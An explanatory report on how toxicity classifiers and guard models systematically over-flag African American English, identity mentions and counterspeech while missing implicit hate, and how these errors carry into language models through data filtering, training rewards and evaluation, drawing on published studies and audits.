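# How language models inherit the errors of the harm classifiers used to train them

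## What is a harm classifier, and how is a language model trained against one?

A harm classifier is a model that scores text for toxicity, hate, bias or another harm. News sites and forums began using these models in the late 2010s to help moderators sort comments. Language model developers have since used them to clean training data, discourage unwanted outputs and grade finished models. A classifier that systematically misjudges one kind of text can therefore affect a language model at several points in its development.

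*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API, a widely used harm classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic. In African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, "his ass" can simply mean "him", so the two sentences can mean the same thing.

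Suppose a developer uses this classifier at every stage, and nobody asks an AAE speaker whether the sentence is rude. While assembling training data, the developer discards every text that scores above 0.5, including the sentence, so the language model never learns from it. The model may still learn the construction from a text that was not discarded, and write the sentence itself. The classifier then gives the sentence 0.95 again, and the sentence is blocked or, if training is still under way, the model is penalized for writing it. Finally, the developer tests the model by counting the outputs that the classifier labels toxic, and the sentence is counted among them.

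This pipeline is a composite, but developers have used every step in it. The scores date from 2019 and Jigsaw has retrained the model since, so the same sentence may score differently today. The pattern extends well beyond that sentence. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compared Perspective's scores for tweets with and without AAE expressions. The highest-scoring fifth began at 0.25 for tweets without them and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag more than a fifth of the tweets with AAE expressions. Some of that gap could come from differences in what the tweets were about.

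### African American English

AAE is also called African American Language, African American Vernacular English and Ebonics. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, describes it as a native variety for some African Americans and a second variety for others. Many African Americans use it only in some settings, or not at all. Researchers usually compare it with mainstream English, which they also call white-aligned or standard American English.

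Linguists regard AAE, like every other variety of a language, as a rule-governed system. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon reference site, lists 18 of its regular patterns in grammar and sound.

Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Speakers use it only for situations that can recur. They can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" about pools in general, but the same sentence about one particular pool is ungrammatical, because that pool's location doesn't change.

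AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the form of "to be" that links a subject to its description. "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" are both grammatical in AAE, as the linguist Lisa Green records in *Predicative noun phrases*. Yet speakers almost always keep the verb in "I'm" and "it's". If they were dropping words carelessly, they would drop those verbs too.

### From people's labels to a score

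Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe the method, which they used to build a classifier for personal attacks among Wikipedia editors. They started with 63 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid crowdworkers to label about 116,000 of them. Only about 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, which was too few to train on, so they added comments from users whom moderators had blocked for attacking others. About 17% of those comments were attacks.

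At least ten people read each comment and marked whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed, so the team tried two ways of combining their answers into one label. The first was a majority vote, which labeled each comment as either an attack or not. The second kept the fraction, so a comment that seven of ten people called an attack got the label 0.7. The classifier trained on fractions performed better, even at predicting the majority vote.

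The classifier was simple. Its input was the short character strings in a comment, which helps with misspelled insults. Training adjusted the weights on those strings until the output came close to the labels. The output, called the classifier score, is a number between 0 and 1. In this case, it predicts the fraction of crowdworkers who would call the comment an attack.

The classifier therefore predicts people's opinions. Wulczyn and colleagues found that it predicted the pooled verdict of ten people better than the pooled verdict of three other people did. This is an impressive result for scoring millions of comments, but it also means that if the labellers misread a dialect, the classifier will learn to misread it too. The team knew little about its 4,053 labellers, and acknowledged that the labellers' idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's community.

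### What Perspective API measures

Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free online service, in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. A client sends in a text and gets back a score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text, but most research on language models uses only the toxicity score.

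The model behind Perspective API has changed over time. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that reads text as raw bytes, which makes it harder to evade with odd spellings. The successor's training set held 38 million human-labelled records in many languages, skewed heavily towards English.

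Jigsaw defines toxicity by a comment's effect on a reader, which depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. Perspective receives none of that information, so it gives the same text the same score in every context, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They also found that the instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it is either rude or likely to drive people away, although the definition requires both.

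Researchers disagree about how to interpret the score. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates its scores, meaning that it adjusts them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a set of comments of which half were toxic, unlike any real collection of text. On a half-toxic set, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 1% of texts are toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kind as before, the odds become 19 × (1/99), or about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. The score also doesn't measure severity. A text that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more severe.

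### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, the point at which false alarms and misses are roughly equal in number on a random sample of comments. With that threshold, their classifier caught 63% of attacks and flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. In 10,000 random comments, of which about 90 would be attacks, it would catch about 57 attacks, miss about 33, and flag about 34 harmless comments.

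| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Harmless comments | 34 | 9,876 | 9,910 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags (over-flagging), here 34 of 9,910, or 0.34%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through (missed harm), here 33 of 90, or 37%. Because harmless texts are much more common than harmful ones, a low false positive rate can still produce a lot of over-flagging. In this table, 34 of the 91 flagged comments, more than a third, are harmless.

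An overall rate can also hide a blind spot, a kind of text on which the classifier errs systematically. Suppose 100 of the 9,910 harmless comments were in AAE, and 20 of the 34 false alarms were among them. The false positive rate would then be 20% for AAE and 0.14% for everything else. The overall rate would still be 0.34%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem with AAE.

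Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered a large collection of web pages by Perspective score. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the share of documents kept from 85% to 22%. A threshold that suits a moderator, who reads the flagged comments, may not suit a filter, because nobody reads what it discards. Early on, Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and recommended it as an aid to human moderators.

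### What a language model learns from text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all positions, of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −ln *p* is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one given 0.01. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. The unfiltered model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 on web text set aside for testing, which is a perplexity of about 11. This means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eleven equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

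A researcher can compute loss and perplexity on African American English (AAE) text alone. These figures partly measure dialect coverage, which is how well a model predicts, understands and can produce text in a dialect. They measure only prediction, so a model could do tolerably well on them and still misunderstand an AAE speaker's request or never answer in the dialect.

### Where a judge acts on a model

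Harm classifiers are one kind of judge, an automated scorer that developers use to filter, reward or grade text. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are another; they are language models that developers have tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. Reward models, which developers train on people's preferences between replies, also serve as judges, and so does a general-purpose language model when a developer prompts it for a verdict. Researchers call any method that lowers a model's toxic output detoxification. A judge can enter the process at these points:

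- Filtering the training data. The judge scores each document before training begins, and the developer drops those above a threshold. The model then has to learn language from what remains.
- Further training on "clean" text. The developer takes a finished model and continues next-token prediction on text that the judge scored as harmless. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the share of non-toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%, by Perspective's scores.
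- Steering or rejection during generation. The model's weights stay as they are. In steering, a judge's signal shifts the model's internal state at each step towards text that would score lower. In rejection, the model writes several candidates and the system picks one by score: Welbl and colleagues allowed up to four, stopped at the first one below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring one.
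- Reward in reinforcement learning. The language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes replies, and a judge scores them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable and low-scoring kinds less so.
- Evaluation. The developer collects the model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts and reports how many the judge flags. In the RealToxicityPrompts test, a model continues 100,000 sentence openings from the web 25 times each, and any continuation with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 counts as toxic.

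Filtering, further training and reinforcement learning all affect the model's weights, so classifier errors at these stages can alter what the model knows or tends to write. Errors in steering or rejection affect only the outputs, and a developer can undo them by switching the classifier off. Evaluation doesn't change the model, but it influences which model a developer releases and which detoxification method other developers copy.

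Perspective has served in several of these roles. Its engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate outputs and to remove harmful text from training data. Of the 241 research papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Some projects did both. Welbl and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test that the models would later face. They used a separate classifier to reject outputs, so that the tool removing bad outputs would not also grade the rest.

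## Why do harm classifiers misjudge some groups' language?

A harm classifier learns from labelled examples, so most of its systematic errors come from who labelled the examples, how researchers collected them, what the labellers could see and what question they were answering. Researchers found most of this between 2017 and 2021 by studying classifiers that developers have since retrained or replaced. Their studies explain where the errors came from, but don't measure how large the errors are in today's classifiers.

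### Labellers who misread a dialect

Sap and colleagues, whose 2019 paper supplied the "his ass" example, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. One held about 25,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other held about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The team estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, using a program that had learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with many Black residents. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the second.

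Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in AAE and 9% of those in white-aligned English. In the other set, the rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. These rates probably understate the problem, because they are calculated as if the labels were correct. If crowdworkers called a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it too, the flag counts as correct.

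The AAE tweets in these sets might really have been ruder, so a correlation doesn't show that the crowdworkers were wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets from the two sets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet, 143 saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and 81 saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

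| Question | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so at least some of the "offensive" labels depended on what the workers didn't know. However, besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions explained that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing who is speaking from the effect of being told that these words are harmless. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

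A later paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), gives little support to the idea that Black labellers would solve the problem. In its first study, 641 people rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. White and Black participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (*r* = 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. The gap in ratings of racism was wider for posts containing a reclaimed slur, meaning a slur that members of the targeted group have taken up for their own use.

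The same beliefs had a much larger effect on missed harm. For posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings. This evidence suggests that a developer who recruits labellers without asking about their views takes a bigger risk with anti-Black posts than with AAE ones. In a pilot analysis, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts tracked the ratings of people high in racist beliefs more closely than those of people low in them, but the difference fell just short of significance.

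### Words that appear mostly in abuse

A classifier can learn a bad rule even if every label is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues found this in a Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic. If the training set was similar, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). On such data, a classifier that treats the word itself as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not, and it gets few examples that would teach it to tell an insult from a self-description. It therefore over-flags identity mentions, which are words that name a social group.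 *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

Dixon and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity words harmlessly, enough to bring the worst-affected words into line with the average. For comparison, they trained a control classifier with the same number of random Wikipedia passages. They ran both classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates, and added up how far each word's false positive rate was from the overall rate. Balancing the data cut this total by 29%, while adding random passages raised it by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly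 changed. This is the clearest causal evidence for any explanation here, because the two classifiers differed only in the passages added. Most of the unevenness remained, though, so the imbalance they corrected was not the whole cause.

Sampling can also link a dialect to abuse in the training data. Abusive tweets are rare, so researchers often search for them with lists of suspect words. The search for the 25,000-tweet set began with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber write in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that some of those terms are common among AAE speakers on Twitter, so the set contains too much AAE, much of it in tweets with words that labellers marked as offensive. Sap and colleagues also found that a simple classifier trained on this set treated "yankees" and "bird" as evidence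 that a tweet was harmless. Both words are in Hatebase, so the search presumably brought in tweets about baseball and birds, which labellers then marked as harmless.

### A check across five datasets

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the dialect gap was limited to one or two datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two above. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, from users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods, and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, from users whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods. The classifiers gave nine of the 11 harmful labels more often to black-aligned tweets. Of the other two labels, one showed no significant difference, and the other, for racism, was given more often to white-aligned tweets but was very rare in both groups.

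The team then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word, either the "-a" spelling of the n-word or "bitch". In the table, a ratio of 2 means black-aligned tweets got the label twice as often as white-aligned ones.

| Training data and label | All tweets | With the "-a" spelling | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 set labelled by researchers: sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
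| 2016 set labelled by activists: sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 25,000-tweet set: hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 25,000-tweet set: offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2017 harassment set: harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 100,000-tweet set: hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| 100,000-tweet set: abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most of the gaps shrink when the tweets being compared contain the same word, and a few disappear or reverse. Much of the disparity therefore comes from how often each group uses certain words. The "-a" spelling was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. But something other than these two words also contributes, most obviously where the gap for "hateful" grows to 2.73. The second row suggests that expert labellers may not be enough, since feminist and anti-racist activists labelled that set.

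Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences in content could account for some of the gap, since nobody had checked which of the test tweets were abusive. But they thought white-aligned tweets were more likely to contain racism and hate speech, and the classifiers mostly showed the opposite.

### Missing speakers and missing conversations

Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who wrote it. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues collected tweets in which non-binary users had used slurs without apparent malice. They turned these into 109 templates and filled each with eight different slurs, one at a time. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% of the same posts harmful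 when they assumed the author was an outsider.

So the right label for roughly two-thirds of these posts depends on the author, and a classifier that sees only text must be wrong about either the insider's use or the outsider's. Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged many harmless posts by insiders and caught less than half of the harmful ones by outsiders. They also failed on posts where the wording, such as the use of "us", showed whether the author was an insider. Of the posts of this kind that Perspective flagged, only 8% were harmful. These rates don't apply to ordinary tweets, because Dorn and colleagues picked tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic.

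Telling language models that a post's author was an insider didn't solve the problem. The team gave three models, including GPT-3.5, this information and four worked examples, but of the insider posts each model flagged, annotators considered at most 40% harmful.

Counterspeech, which answers or rebuts hateful speech, often has to repeat the words it objects to. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective's toxicity score on hateful statements and experts' replies to them. The score flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. Much of the necessary context is in the text itself, in phrases such as "the charge that", so the errors are partly a failure to use available context. *HateCheck* (2020), an earlier set of tests, found that all four models it covered did far worse on reclaimed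 slurs than on hateful ones, and that three of them misclassified most counterspeech.

The evidence on whether labellers misjudge comments because they can't see the conversation is less clear. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of labellers and showed only one group the preceding comment. The groups' verdicts differed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only with the preceding comment, and four only without it. Toxic comments were rare, and the groups agreed on only seven of the 20 that either judged toxic. With three labellers per comment, ordinary disagreement could explain a good part of this difference.

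Later work doesn't settle the direction of the effect. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) relabelled 10,000 posts and found that labellers saw less toxicity when they could read the preceding post. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave classifiers the preceding comment as an extra input, the classifiers did no better. The team suspected that too few training comments depended on context for a classifier to learn to use it.

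### A definition looser than the name

Small changes in the question labellers are asked can change their labels. In the experiment of Sap and colleagues, the control group called 26.9% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive to themselves, but called 42.5% of the same tweets possibly offensive to someone. A classifier trained on answers to the second question flags far more AAE, even if no labeller misreads a word.

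Perspective's labelling instructions are looser than its published definition, which creates a mismatch of this kind. For example, a labeller who finds a profane joke between friends rude could mark it as toxic, although nobody would leave the conversation over it. No study has isolated how much of Perspective's over-flagging comes from this mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw hasn't documented who its labellers were or how it chose the comments, so outsiders can measure the disparities but can't tell how much each possible cause contributes.

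People can widen the mismatch by using a score to measure something other than what the classifier was trained to detect. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, while toxicity covers rudeness in general. A researcher who uses a toxicity score to find hate speech will pick up harmless swearing and miss politely worded bigotry, even if the classifier predicts toxicity labels perfectly. Hartmann and colleagues found several papers that made this kind of substitution without acknowledging it.

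### Why one shortcut produces both errors

Over-flagging and missed harm look like opposite faults, one of strictness and one of leniency. Both can come from relying on surface words. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) searched three datasets for 1,532 slurs and 298 swearwords. Its counts for the 100,000-tweet set are:

| Label | Contains a listed word | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,673 | 2,292 |
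| Abusive | 23,755 | 3,395 |
| Spam or harmless | 5,517 | 62,364 |

A classifier that flagged only the tweets containing a listed word would agree with the labels on 89% of tweets. It would also flag 5,517 tweets that labellers considered neither hateful nor abusive, and miss 46% of the hateful ones. Real classifiers use more information than a word list, but training rewards them for finding this shortcut, and the 11% of tweets it mislabels are the hard cases. The shortcut is almost unavoidable in the 25,000-tweet set, where only 220 tweets contain no listed word and only 22 of those are hate speech.

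*Latent Hatred* (2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages a group, and notes that it lacks the clear verbal signals that keyword-based systems depend on. In 2021, Sap and colleagues used posts including "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" and "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". A classifier that relied only on swearwords would wrongly rate the first as more harmful than the second.

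Dorn and colleagues measured this reliance on words. The choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in the harm scores that three language models gave by default, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments.

Moving the threshold can't correct a wrong ranking, because it only trades one kind of error for the other. Switching to a different score can involve a similar trade-off. When Gligorić and colleagues tested Perspective, its toxicity score flagged 20% of the counterspeech and missed 37% of the hateful statements, while its insult score flagged 4% and missed 61%.

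### Telling a mistake from a disagreement

People disagree about what is offensive, and some of that disagreement is legitimate. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators judging transcribed speech were unanimous on only 66% of the samples at first, and on all but one after long discussion. Discussion can produce agreement by wearing people down, but the result suggests that a lot of initial disagreement comes from missing information or hasty reading rather than conflicting values.

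We can recognize a label as mistaken if it rests on a false belief about what the text means or who is speaking, and a reader who learned the truth would change it. Someone who takes "his ass" for an insult has misunderstood the sentence. Averaging more opinions doesn't help. Suppose one labeller in ten speaks African American English, and only that labeller reads the phrase correctly. If the label is the fraction of labellers who called the text toxic, it would be 0.9, because nine misreadings were counted as opinions.

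Inconsistency is easier to prove, because it doesn't require deciding where offensiveness begins. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" should get the same label under any standard. The same is true of a sentence in AAE and its mainstream equivalent, provided that speakers of both varieties agree that the two match in tone and literal meaning. A score can also be wrong by the developer's own definition, as when a classifier meant to detect hate speech flags a complaint about mosquito bites.

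Informed people still disagree about some texts. Davidson and colleagues ask what should happen when a white user directs the "-a" spelling at a Black user, and say that the answer may depend on how the two know each other. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (*r* = 0.25), and no fact about the posts would show them to be wrong. For such texts, the developer has to choose whose judgment the classifier should predict. Critics can dispute that choice, but the resulting score is an error only if it departs from the standard the developer chose.

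## Do current safety judges still make these errors?

Current safety judges mostly still make these errors. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 found over-flagging and missed harm in commercial moderation services, filters for training data and guard models. General-purpose language models now do much better than older classifiers on simple, friendly sentences about a social group, but they still misjudge reclaimed slurs. Auditors often test systems that are a year or two old, so these findings may not hold for the newest models.

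### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services that websites use to screen comments. Between March and August 2024, each service received texts from four research datasets, balanced between hateful and harmless texts. The table covers three of the datasets. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

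| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
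| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

All five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and three missed more than 40% of the hateful posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where the hate is often implied. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published that dataset, so the test may have resembled Perspective's training data.

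Some of these errors come from the threshold. On the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences with implied hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet it ranked a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. On HateXplain it did this only 70% of the time, so the ranking itself was poor.

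Error rates also depend on the datasets' labels, which can be wrong. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues therefore ran a second test that relies much less on labels. They replaced the marginalized group named in a sentence with the matching majority group and compared the two scores. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, this is the audit's clearest evidence that the services react to the group named. Words for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average. Words for Latino people usually lowered it slightly compared with "white", which could mean that the services under-protect Latino people. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

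Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral sentences that seemed to be flagged only for naming a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of each service's false positives. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%. Implicit hate was the largest or second-largest category of false negatives for every service, at 19% to 28%. The two researchers also thought that 13% of Perspective's false positives were in fact hateful, so the table probably somewhat overstates how often Perspective wrongly flags text.

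### Filters and guard models on web text

Developers of language models use other judges too, and Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited seven of them. Four were filters for training data:

- Hatebase, a list of slurs.
- Shutterstock, a list of sexual words that developers used to filter C4, a large web dataset.
- The toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training dataset.
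- HateBERT, a model that its developers trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

The other three were guard models of similar size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

The team searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sentences that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a named person. They looked up the named people in Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and country of birth. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences, and no filter flagged another 257,210 from the same documents.

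The next table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned a given group, within the 72,659.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
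| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people at least about 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The sexual word list was the only filter that did the same. The guard models also flagged women more often than men. The paper gives two conflicting rates for how often Llama Guard flagged non-binary people: 18.9% in its table, which is slightly below the rate for men, and 30% or more in its text.

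The differences between world regions were even larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined. Its rate was 6.5% for Western Europe, 7.5% for Western Asia and 11.5% for Northern Europe. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of sentences that mentioned Central America and 82.7% of those that mentioned East Asia.

The systems often disagreed with each other. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Both agreed more closely with the sexual word list (about 0.50) than with Llama Guard (0.34 for MD-Judge and 0.30 for Qwen3Guard).

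The guard models also marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 unflagged sentences (roughly 1.5% to 4%) as unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues count these as harm that the filters missed, though they are only the guard models' verdicts. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is meant to detect. The 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged for toxicity or prejudice are more relevant, though nobody checked all of them by hand.

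### Were the flagged sentences harmless?

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged.

These figures don't mean that about nine in ten flags are wrong, because the team deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. When two judges disagree, a person must overrule one of them unless the judges define harm differently. The students were also reluctant to remove anything. They agreed with each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies about 72% agreement by chance. If both removed text at similar rates, each must have kept roughly five sentences in six, whether or not the systems had flagged them.

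A student's recommendation to keep a text also didn't always mean the text was harmless. The team had asked the students to consider both the harm a text might do and what would be lost by removing it. One student recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented, but a developer could reasonably want to filter it out.

The differences between groups have a similar problem, because the guard models may be reacting largely to sexual content, whoever it is about. Web pages that mention transgender people or women include a lot of pornography and sex advertising, and the sexual word list matched 76.8% of the transgender sentences but only 48.5% of the cisgender ones. The regional results fit this explanation too. Of the Central American sentences, 99.3% contained a listed sexual word, which can't be typical of writing about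 Central America. Across the ten regions, Qwen3Guard's flag rate correlated strongly with the share of sentences containing such a word (*r* = 0.93, calculated from the published rates). The audit didn't compare sentences with similar content, or report how many of each group's flagged sentences the students would keep.

The table leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged, which can further distort the filters' rates. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. Filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 50 of them for sexual words, and 20 about the second, 15 of them for sexual words. Among flagged sentences, the sexual word list's rate would be 50% for the first group and 75% for the second, even though the list flagged 5% of all sentences about the first group and only 1.5% of those about the second.

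Finally, the guard models saw each sentence alone, as if a user had typed it to a chatbot, which makes a line from a history page or a film review easier to misread. They flagged one sentence, apparently from a review, that discussed the best characters in a film, mentioned a drag queen and used "dyke" as a description. The annotators would have kept it. Such cases show that over-flagging happens on real web text, but we can't tell from the audit how common it is or how much more it affects one group than another. The identity-swap test in *Lost in Moderation* supports a stronger conclusion about group names, though it covered different systems.

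### What language models do better

Safety judges have improved most clearly on harmless mentions of identity. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined the names of 125 groups with positive phrases to make 318,750 sentences, then scored them with seven systems. On the sentences without slurs, five of the systems, including the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, gave average hate scores below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. That is still a low score, and it doesn't mean that Perspective flagged a tenth of the sentences. The groups also included white nationalists and "stupid people", which may have raised the averages. But general-purpose models are clearly less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of hate.

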